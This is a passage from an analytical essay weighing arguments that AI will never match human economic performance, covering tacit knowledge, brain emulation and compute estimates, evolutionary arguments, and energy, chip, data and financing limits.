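Machines can also keep learning after their training ends. Developers can retrain a model on recent cases, and a language model can use information it first meets during a task, such as a hospital's new rules for giving a drug. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that no learning system will stay reliable while conditions keep changing, though they offer no proof. They predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of symbols that were absent from their training.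 Taken literally, that prediction is already wrong. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and its training data could not have contained a disproof because nobody had found one before. A defender could reply that the rules of mathematics never change, while those of a family or a market do, so the prediction remains open for less stable kinds of work.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* concedes that flawed benchmarks don't prove its thesis. Flaws in a test can weaken the evidence that a machine has an ability without showing that it lacks the ability. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that models achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to keep the answers out of training data.

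### Would the argument justify "never"?

If the argument were sound, machines could never do the many jobs that require people to adapt to new situations, because no amount of time or money would produce the missing models. But most of the support for it concerns what mathematicians can do now. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. Such a revolution would be very hard to achieve, but it isn't impossible.

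Rapaport separates the claim that nobody knows how to model complex systems from the claim that no method could exist. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith's book argues for the first and then asserts the second, relying partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. The book contains no proof comparable to the one showing that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Landgrebe and Smith attribute the limit on modeling complex systems to the foundations of human mathematical skill, which they think are almost certainly biological. Even if people have such a limit, it is less clear that it will remain a barrier now that machines do original mathematics.

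### Conversation as a test

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already applied the argument to conversation. They considered conversation necessary for AGI, and thought that most of the work AGI might do would require a similar grasp of language. For example, a robot that moves goods has to understand a shouted warning, and software that processes loan applications has to understand what applicants write. They named three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly. The first is that conversations don't fit any known type of mathematical model, partly because each remark depends on much more than the one before it. The second is that conversations vary too much for anyone ever to collect enough examples, and the third is that speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid.

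Language models have since overcome these problems well enough to hold long conversations on almost any subject. They take account of thousands of earlier words, not just the last remark. Children and models can learn language without encountering most of the astronomical number of possible conversations, because new sentences largely reuse familiar patterns. By 2024, Smith himself listed "language production and interpretation" among the tasks for which AI had shown the required capacity.

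Landgrebe and Smith still deny that chatbots have real conversations. They argue that the software doesn't understand its own output and can't meet people's more demanding psychological needs. Even if they are right, a customer who asks a chatbot to change a booking mainly wants the booking changed. The 2019 paper did allow for useful dialogue in highly restricted contexts, but current models are useful far outside them. This is a good reason to be wary when Landgrebe and Smith apply the same reasoning to management or care work.

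### "We can know more than we can tell"

In 1945 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Smith (1988), in *Knowing How vs. Knowing That*, complained that analytic philosophers still concentrated on knowledge in the form of statements. Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to state the physics. Polanyi thought science also depends on such *tacit knowledge*, which students acquire by working alongside a master.

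The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this kind of observation to argue against AI in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers of the time assumed that intelligence works by manipulating symbols according to rules, and that all knowledge can be expressed as such symbols and rules. Dreyfus replied that beginners follow rules but experts mostly don't. An experienced driver or chess master sees at once what to do, thanks to long practice and a sense of what matters. He also thought that much of this know-how comes from having a body and growing up among other people. That would be a problem for software alone, but less obviously for a robot that learned by acting in the world.

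Economists took up the idea much later. Autor (2014) notes in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that a programmer had to understand every step of a task before a computer could do it. So computers took over bookkeeping, clerical work and other tasks with explicit rules. They were much less able to do jobs that required professional judgment, which tend to be highly paid, or cleaning and personal care, which tend to be poorly paid. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012, as employment shifted towards both ends of the pay scale.

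Autor described two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so it needs less skill. For instance, a robot can fit windshields on an assembly line, but replacing a broken windshield on a customer's car still took a technician. Engineers can also have the machine learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules.

Learning from examples has worked so well that Autor has nearly reversed his earlier view. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, calls AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" and says it is weak with facts, numbers and rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, similarly argues that language models can meet the conditions for tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies set in 1990, though Davies denied that neural networks could.

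Smith still considers unwritten skill a barrier, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* claims that nobody could ever supply training data for practical intelligence that works unconsciously. But training data don't have to be written instructions. Cameras and sensors can record what skilled workers do, and machines can also learn by trial and error, much as a child learns to ride a bicycle. Smith cites Polanyi's example of trainee radiologists, who gradually learn to see structures in X-ray images while listening to an expert describe them. Developers train image-reading software in a similar way, by pairing scans with experts' findings.

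*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) argues that the intelligence is in the people whose writing the models absorb. On this account, models improved on the problems it examines because people had written more about them, not because the models reasoned better. The researchers tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, and found that models and people responded very differently. They also describe "overshadowing", in which a model gives the familiar answer even when a small change to the question makes that answer nonsensical. That would be a real danger for an insurer, because an unusual claim can look almost identical to a standard one. But the researchers expect models to match people on the new puzzle soon, so the result is evidence of a lag, not a permanent barrier. Copying human answers also can't explain how models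 have produced proofs that no human had written.

The argument from tacit knowledge therefore holds for programs that need someone to spell out the rules. It doesn't show that machines will never learn human work, because machines can learn skills that nobody knows how to describe.

### What happened to the tasks that seemed safe

Some of these writers named particular tasks, though not all of them said "never".

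| Task | Named by | Claim | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Dreyfus, 1965 | Programs of the day couldn't play even amateur chess | Phones beat the strongest players |
| Identifying a bird; writing a persuasive paragraph | Autor, 2014 | Not currently possible | Software does both |
| Open-ended conversation | Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Mathematically impossible | Language models converse on almost any subject |
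| Reading medical scans to diagnose and treat disease | Smith, 2024 | Probably never | Software reads many scans, but doctors remain in charge |
| Managing a company; commanding a special forces squadron | Smith, 2024 | Probably never | People still do both |
| Replacing a broken windshield; organizing a closet | Autor, 2014 | Not currently possible | Still mostly human work |
| Babysitting in an unfamiliar home | Gary Marcus, 2024 | Not by the end of 2025 | Still human work |

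Computers came to beat the best chess players in a way that Dreyfus's account of expertise would not have suggested. The program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. So a machine may not need intuition for a task even if people do.

Smith's claim about medical scans was out of date when he made it, because US regulators had already authorized hundreds of AI products for radiology. His claim also covered every task that involves creativity, which is hard to defend after the mathematical results of 2026. An employer gets the same work whether the creativity belongs to the systems or, as Landgrebe and Smith hold, to the engineers who built them.

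Smith took the babysitting example from a list by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet that AI wouldn't manage such tasks by the end of 2025. The list also included mountain biking on forest trails, caring for a frail person, and driving reliably in an unfamiliar place with handwritten signs. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but their operators generally map the streets first, so the taxis don't meet Marcus's condition that the place be unfamiliar.

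The tasks machines have mastered mostly produce text, game moves or labels, and developers had or could generate huge numbers of examples. The remaining tasks tend to require a body or long-term responsibility for other people. Machines' record so far is a reason to distrust anyone's intuition about which tasks are safe from automation, but the remaining tasks could be hard in ways the earlier ones were not.

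### Many separate ingredients

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, makes the more modest sceptical argument that general intelligence needs many ingredients and no single advance can supply them all. Bakshi merged 30 candidates into 23. To stay on the list, an ingredient had to be necessary for any general intelligence and supported by at least two independent bodies of evidence. The six Bakshi examines most closely include connecting words to things in the world, reasoning about causes, and modeling other people's incentives.

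Bakshi considers these ingredients *non-reducible*, meaning that nobody can fully restate one in terms of another. The idea comes from Jerry Fodor's work on sciences such as economics, whose laws don't translate directly into physics. Bakshi concludes that making models larger cannot by itself produce AGI, because progress on one ingredient isn't progress on the rest.

That conclusion doesn't follow from non-reducibility alone, because non-reducibility concerns how people explain things, not what causes them. Nobody can restate contract law in terms of brain cells, but the same brain can learn contract law and work out why a machine has broken down. Likewise, one training method might improve several of Bakshi's ingredients at once. Bakshi accepts that some of them may prove reducible, or that systems already under development may supply them. He also gives five predictions and the results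 that would count against each.

Some ingredients also matter less for paid work than for general intelligence. Bakshi argues, for example, that a system whose symbols have no connection to the physical world can't be a witness or a party to a contract, but bookkeeping software doesn't need to be either.

Even if all 23 ingredients are separate and necessary, engineers could still add them one at a time, as in Davidson's model, which treats AGI as a set of unrelated abilities. The argument would justify concluding that AI will never surpass human economic performance only if at least one ingredient were beyond every possible machine. Bakshi doesn't claim that, and expects only that the research will take longer than supporters of scaling think.

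## Do the brain and evolution show that it can be done?

People do every job with physical bodies and brains, so at least one kind of physical system can do all human work. This is an *existence proof*, a case showing that something is possible, and it is the main argument against an in-principle barrier. No law of nature rules out a physical system with a nurse's judgment, because nurses are such systems. A sceptic who says that machines can never, in principle, do all human work has to name something that people have and no machine could have.

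Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out one version of the argument with three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

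He uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and his conclusion assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. So even if his argument succeeds, AI could still progress very slowly or be permanently banned.

Someone could reject the first premise by holding that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence that anything nonphysical changes what people do. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block attacked the third premise, arguing that an emulated brain might have no mind. Whether it has a mind matters a great deal for ethics but hardly at all for an economic test, which assesses only the work it does. Most of the dispute about work is therefore over the second premise and whether emulation is the only route.

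Engineers have at least two other options. They could build something that does the same work as a brain by different means, or rerun the kind of evolutionary search that produced brains.

### Simulating the brain's physics

The boldest case for simulation uses the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*. The older Church-Turing thesis, which is about mathematics, holds that a simple idealized computer can calculate anything a person could by mechanically following rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical counterpart, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can.

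In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup>,

where ħ is a constant and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy. If the brain is a finite physical system that obeys such laws, it follows from the principle that a quantum computer could simulate it as accurately as anyone liked.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* makes three objections. One is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. This is true, but the existence proof doesn't depend on the principle. Even if the brain relied on a process that no computer could carry out, as Penrose suggests, another kind of machine could use the same process. The principle adds only that a computer would be enough.

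Landgrebe and Smith also make the general point that nobody could obtain the inputs. A simulation would need H and the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This is a very good reason not to expect an atom-by-atom copy of anyone's brain, but doing a nurse's work doesn't require one. A nurse's atoms are never arranged the same way twice, yet she stays competent, so most of that detail can't matter to her work. The practical problem is to find out which details do matter.

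They also object that an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history of a non-ergodic system, so it couldn't predict an open environment. But a simulated brain connected to cameras and microphones wouldn't need to predict its environment, because it could respond to events as they happened, the way a nurse does.

They accept that their position is compatible with simulation in principle, so they are in effect claiming that the barrier is practical but permanent.

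### Doing the work by other means

Their objection about missing equations doesn't apply to machines that work differently from brains. The Wright brothers didn't need equations for a bird's muscles to build an airplane. Schons makes a similar comparison in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) for language models, which produce humanlike sentences with an architecture unlike the brain's, much as airplanes fly with engines and metal frames.

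Supporters of this route sometimes cite the *universal approximation theorems* for neural networks. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε above zero, there is a network g with a single hidden layer such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

for every input x in the set. If good work is a function from situations to actions, some network can represent it.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't show that training on finite data will find the network. It also assumes a fixed function on a bounded domain, while new situations keep arising in life. They are right that the theorem doesn't prove AGI, and they concede that it shows the capacity to represent behavior isn't the bottleneck.

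But building a machine that works differently from the brain doesn't depend on the theorem. It requires that there be another way to do the same job. For many tasks there is, since computers already play chess and prove theorems without anything like a brain's wiring. Physics can't settle whether this is true of all paid work.

### How much computation would it take?

If matching a brain took more computation than any conceivable computer could supply, the existence proof would have little practical value. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating the requirement. He measures it in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer does each second.

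The method he trusts most adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Suppose, for example, that 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, each pass on one signal a second, and that modeling a signal takes ten operations. The total is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Estimates of this kind range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, depending mainly on how much detail the model needs. He gives less weight to a method that starts with the computation machines use to approximate the function of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain.

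Physics also suggests a limit on how much the brain can compute. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and *Landauer's principle* sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. Twenty watts is therefore enough for at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more useful operations than that. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, but he considers it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than the limit.

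He concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. Neuroscientists don't agree on a figure, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low ones.

Computers reached the middle of this range some time ago. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the reduced precision common in AI, and draws up to 700 watts. For high-precision arithmetic, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the specifications of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

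| | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's plausible range | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| More likely than not enough | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Less than 10% chance that more is necessary | 10<sup>21</sup> |
| One LineShine node, at peak | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| All 22,680 LineShine nodes, at peak | 2.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

LineShine has enough raw speed for about 2,700 brains if each requires 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but only about 0.3% of one brain if it requires 10<sup>21</sup>. A computer also has to store the information and move it fast enough.

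Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label a picture but needed about 10<sup>19</sup> for its training. At the central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in thirty years. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, some twenty times as many, yet GPT-4 could not do everything a thirty-year-old can. Either the estimate for the brain is too low or, more probably, the brain learns in ways that engineers haven't matched.

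### How close is brain emulation?

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary doesn't qualify. It might imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory the writer never recorded.

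The best results so far are for fruit flies. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a wiring map of a male fly's central nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons, and within days programmers had connected it to video games, as Leong (2026) describes in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Most of these demonstrations show less than they appear to. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that the fly in the rhythm game had overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the performance came mainly from a flexible program trained on top of the wiring.

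A more careful experiment trained nothing before the test. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 simple model neurons from the wiring of one female fly and put it in a simulated body. One fixed rule converted odors and approaching objects into firing of the sensory neurons, and another converted the firing of the leg neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odor sources in nine arenas with walls in the way. It reached only 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, and 2% when they replayed its leg commands with the senses switched off.

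This network's wiring produced useful behavior even though nobody had supplied an equation for each neuron or the starting state of a real fly. That suggests a brain model can be useful without being complete. But only seven of fifteen known pathways behaved as they do in the animal. A smell activated 68% of the cells in one part of the memory system, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, until the researchers cut one class of connection to 15% of its strength. A wiring map also leaves out electrical links between cells, the neurons' background activity and, as Mineault notes, the exact strength of each synapse.

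Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but data on how those neurons are connected lag far behind. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, sustaining 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. But they derived the wiring from brain scans, which are much too coarse to show individual connections, and the synapses don't change with experience. Because the model lacks a person's wiring, there is no reason to expect it to have a person's skills.

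The missing data are hard to collect even for tiny animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual signals. According to Schons, the most anyone has recorded in the worm *C. elegans* is half of its about 300 neurons, for a few minutes. Researchers also don't know how much hormones, supporting cells and particular proteins matter, so they can't yet say which measurements would be enough.

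Costs are falling, however. Mapping the first worm's wiring cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, while recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron. A new AI tool has cut the human effort of checking the maps about eightyfold. If emulation of a smaller brain succeeds, Schons guesses that a first human emulation might follow by the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. The barrier appears to be practical, since more money, time or better instruments could reduce every obstacle on the list.

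### What evolution's success shows

Chalmers also argues from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) identifies a gap in this reasoning. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Anyone able to ask how hard it was must live on one of those rare planets. Observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet whether it evolves easily or almost never, so we can't use the fact that it evolved on ours to judge how hard it was.

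This conclusion depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand are created, and you know only that you are one of them. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from whichever group exists, so both results remain equally likely. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is evidence for the larger group, so a thousand people becomes a hundred times as likely as ten.

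Applying the self-indication assumption to evolution multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve by about 10<sup>1000</sup>, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. No fossil or experiment could outweigh a factor that large. Some people accept this result, but it seems a poor way to settle a question about biology. Under the self-sampling assumption, evidence can still change the conclusion.

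Intelligence must have evolved among our own ancestors for us to be here asking about it, but it didn't have to evolve elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Similar abilities evolved in crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and in elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a very simple nervous system can't have required extraordinary luck, unless the luck was in something that all these animals inherited.

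That exception matters because nervous systems themselves may have evolved only once. Octopus or crow intelligence might also be of a kind that can't scale up to human ability, just as a chess program can't be extended to do a lawyer's work. No other lineage has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche and driving their closest relatives extinct.

Timing gives some further evidence about the part of the route that only humans completed. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs n hard steps in sequence, the chance of finishing them all by time t is roughly proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Earth needed about 4.5 billion years and had perhaps 1.1 billion left. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that finish as early as Earth did is therefore about

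(4.5/5.6)<sup>n</sup>.

For seven hard steps, this probability is roughly a fifth, which is unremarkable. For a hundred, it is less than one in a billion. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably few hard steps, with at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the calculation doesn't rule out a single hard step, and even one could be astronomically improbable.

Even if intelligence was not especially hard to evolve, repeating the process on computers would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom consider simulating 10<sup>25</sup> neurons, about as many as all living animals have, through a billion years of evolution in one year of computing. They estimate that this would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s, though their stated inputs put the lower end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>. Even the lowest figure is more than a trillion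 times what LineShine can do. A designer could skip much of what evolution did, such as developing immune systems, but nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

Modern AI did not have to retrace all of evolution's route or search blindly, because it learns from text and images that people have already produced. The selection effect also does not apply to AI's record, because people would be here to observe it whether or not machines had learned to converse and prove theorems. The machines' success is therefore evidence that engineers can find at least some of what evolution found.

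### Date, price and method

Proof that human-level AI is possible doesn't establish when it will arrive. People watched birds fly throughout history before anyone flew a powered airplane in 1903. Chalmers, who accepts the argument, put the odds of human-level AI by 2100 at only somewhat better than even, and would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

The brain also doesn't prove that anything can do better than people, which HLMI and FAOL both require. It would be odd if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit of what is possible, and Chalmers finds that implausible. But emulation alone might not exceed the human level, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a cleverer one. The gains would have to come from running the copy faster, changing it, or using many copies together.

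Price is a separate problem. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a brain's 20 watts cost a fifth of a cent an hour, so no law of physics makes intelligence expensive to run. In a comment on the essay *Brain efficiency*, its author estimates that an AI as capable as a person might use about a kilowatt, or 10 cents an hour, which is far less than a wage. Schons calculates that even a very simple simulation of every neuron in a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics chips. If each rents for $2 an hour, the simulation would cost $40,000 an hour. The existence proof is consistent with either machine, but only the cheaper one would surpass people economically.

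People might also fail to find the method. Evolution could have found it by luck, and the ways of learning that make children so efficient may be hard to discover by experiment. Copying a brain would avoid that search, but researchers would first have to identify and measure the details that make it work, and they have not yet done this for a worm.

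## Could energy, chips, data or money run out first?

Researchers find better methods partly by training models, which takes electricity, chips, data and money. All four are finite, but a shortage would justify concluding that AI will never surpass human economic performance only if it permanently kept machines less capable or more expensive than people.

### The least energy a computer can use

The firmest physical limit is again Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit releases at least

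E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit could have been 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. The disorder that disappears inside the chip has to reappear outside it as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

Nvidia's H100 chip spends about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules on one 16-bit arithmetic operation, some 250 million times as much. Engineers can't close most of that gap with chips of the present kind, because one operation switches many transistors and each switch needs spare energy to work reliably. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much they can close. CMOS is the technology behind nearly all digital chips. The energy for one operation is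 roughly

Q × N + C × L × N × V²,

where Q is the energy lost when a transistor switches, N is the number of transistors that switch and of wires that charge up, C is the wires' capacitance per unit of length, L is their average length, and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues allowed Q to be 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum and N to be between 30 and 3,000 for a simple 4-bit operation. (They print the minimum itself as 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, which leaves out the ln 2, but their range for Q comes from other studies.) The wires matter a great deal. On current chips, sending one bit across the chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation.

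They drew values at random from such ranges and got a typical limit of about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate is very uncertain, with one standard deviation either way spanning roughly 40 to 1,000 times. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of AI chips improved 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, chips would reach the 207-fold limit about 22 years after the H100's release in 2022, and after that more computing would take proportionately more electricity.

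This limit applies to only one technology, because the estimate excludes optical and analog chips. It also excludes reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary chips turn into heat. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so a fully reversible computer could in principle go below it.

Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are enough to match a human brain. One H100 can do that on 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if the brain's work took 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, which Carlsmith considered unlikely, a machine would need a million such chips and $70,000 of electricity an hour. Even with chips at the 207-fold efficiency limit, the electricity would cost about $340 an hour. That alone would keep AI more expensive than most workers, unless engineers found a different kind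 of chip or a method that takes less computation.

### Power stations and chip factories

Developers could run short of electrical power for their chips long before chips reach that limit. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the computation used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the biggest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

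| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over many US sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It estimated the power needed from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as many operations as Llama's. But better chips would cut the power fourfold, less precise arithmetic twofold and longer training threefold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. US power stations produced 477 gigawatts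 on average in 2023.

The limit in the last row of the table is the closest to a law of nature. A model trains in steps, each step has to wait for the one before it, and signals take time to pass through the network. Splitting a step among more chips speeds it up only to a point. Assuming present chip networks, this limit is still at least fifteen times the size of the projected run.

The buildout has continued since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's total power demand in 2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's, and finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI announced in April that it had secured the 10 gigawatts of US capacity it had planned for 2029, though it also paused a British project because of energy costs. SpaceX is avoiding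 the wait for grid connections by burning gas on site. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that the turbines at its Colossus 2 site can supply about 2.5 gigawatts, but that emissions rules will eventually let it run only half of them. Local opposition can also limit the power available to sites elsewhere.

Analysts disagree about which shortage will come first. Epoch AI expected it to be power, followed by chips. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that US power will not be a problem and that the main constraint by 2030 will be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on advanced chips. Either shortage would only cause a delay, because companies can build more power stations and chipmaking machines. Epoch AI thought developers could arrange a large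 expansion of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to pay for it.

Chip supply is still growing fast, though more slowly than at the start of the AI boom. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) uses Epoch AI's figures to project about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, up from 20 million in August 2026.

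### Running out of text

Language models learn first from text written by people, which developers can't manufacture. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the supply in tokens, the pieces of text that models process, each about 0.8 of a word. The paper's 2024 revision estimates that the part of the web indexed by search engines holds about 510 trillion tokens, though the figure could be from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but models can usefully read the same text several times. Adjusting for both gives an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

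The largest training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would be 33 times larger in four years, so Villalobos and colleagues estimate a median date of 2028 for using up the stock of public text, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers often train small models on extra text so that they take less computing power to run, which could bring the date forward by a year. Using private messages and social media posts would delay it by only about a year and a half and would violate people's privacy.

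Paying people to write more is barely practical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Models generate text far more cheaply. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But when a model trains repeatedly on such *synthetic data*, its output can lose the variety of human writing and become less realistic.

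A shortage of human text matters much less where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a mathematics problem many times, and developers can train it on the attempts that succeeded. The supply of such problems is practically unlimited. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* estimated that human text would last until at least 2027. It also judged that synthetic data had become a better-established substitute since the arrival of *reasoning models*, which developers train in roughly this way. It could not rule out a data shortage, but judged that developers could overcome one. The forecast date for using up human text has hardly changed, but reaching it now matters less.

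A shortage of text could still matter for work that is hard to grade. Nobody can check within seconds whether a manager chose the right strategy or a nurse calmed a frightened patient, so learning by trial and error is slower and more expensive. Villalobos and colleagues left open whether synthetic data would help much in such areas. But people learn these jobs from a few years of practice and a tiny fraction of the text on the web, so a shortage of text can hold back current training methods without being a permanent barrier to machines.

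### Why progress may slow after 2030

Money has no physical limit, but spending on AI can't exceed what the world produces. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

So far lenders have been willing to help pay for it. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors then provided for the buildout. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while lenders who lack Broadcom's protection and are last in line for repayment get 8.5%. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running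 at more than $47 billion a year. The Information, however, argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck, and cites projections that imply nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030. Both views could be right if lenders can fund the next few years but not the whole decade.

Several things that made recent growth possible can happen only once. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI. The text needed to train models also already existed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI computing, about 15–20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies start at 20% and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, they will use about 80% of the total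 within five years. After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the whole industry's.

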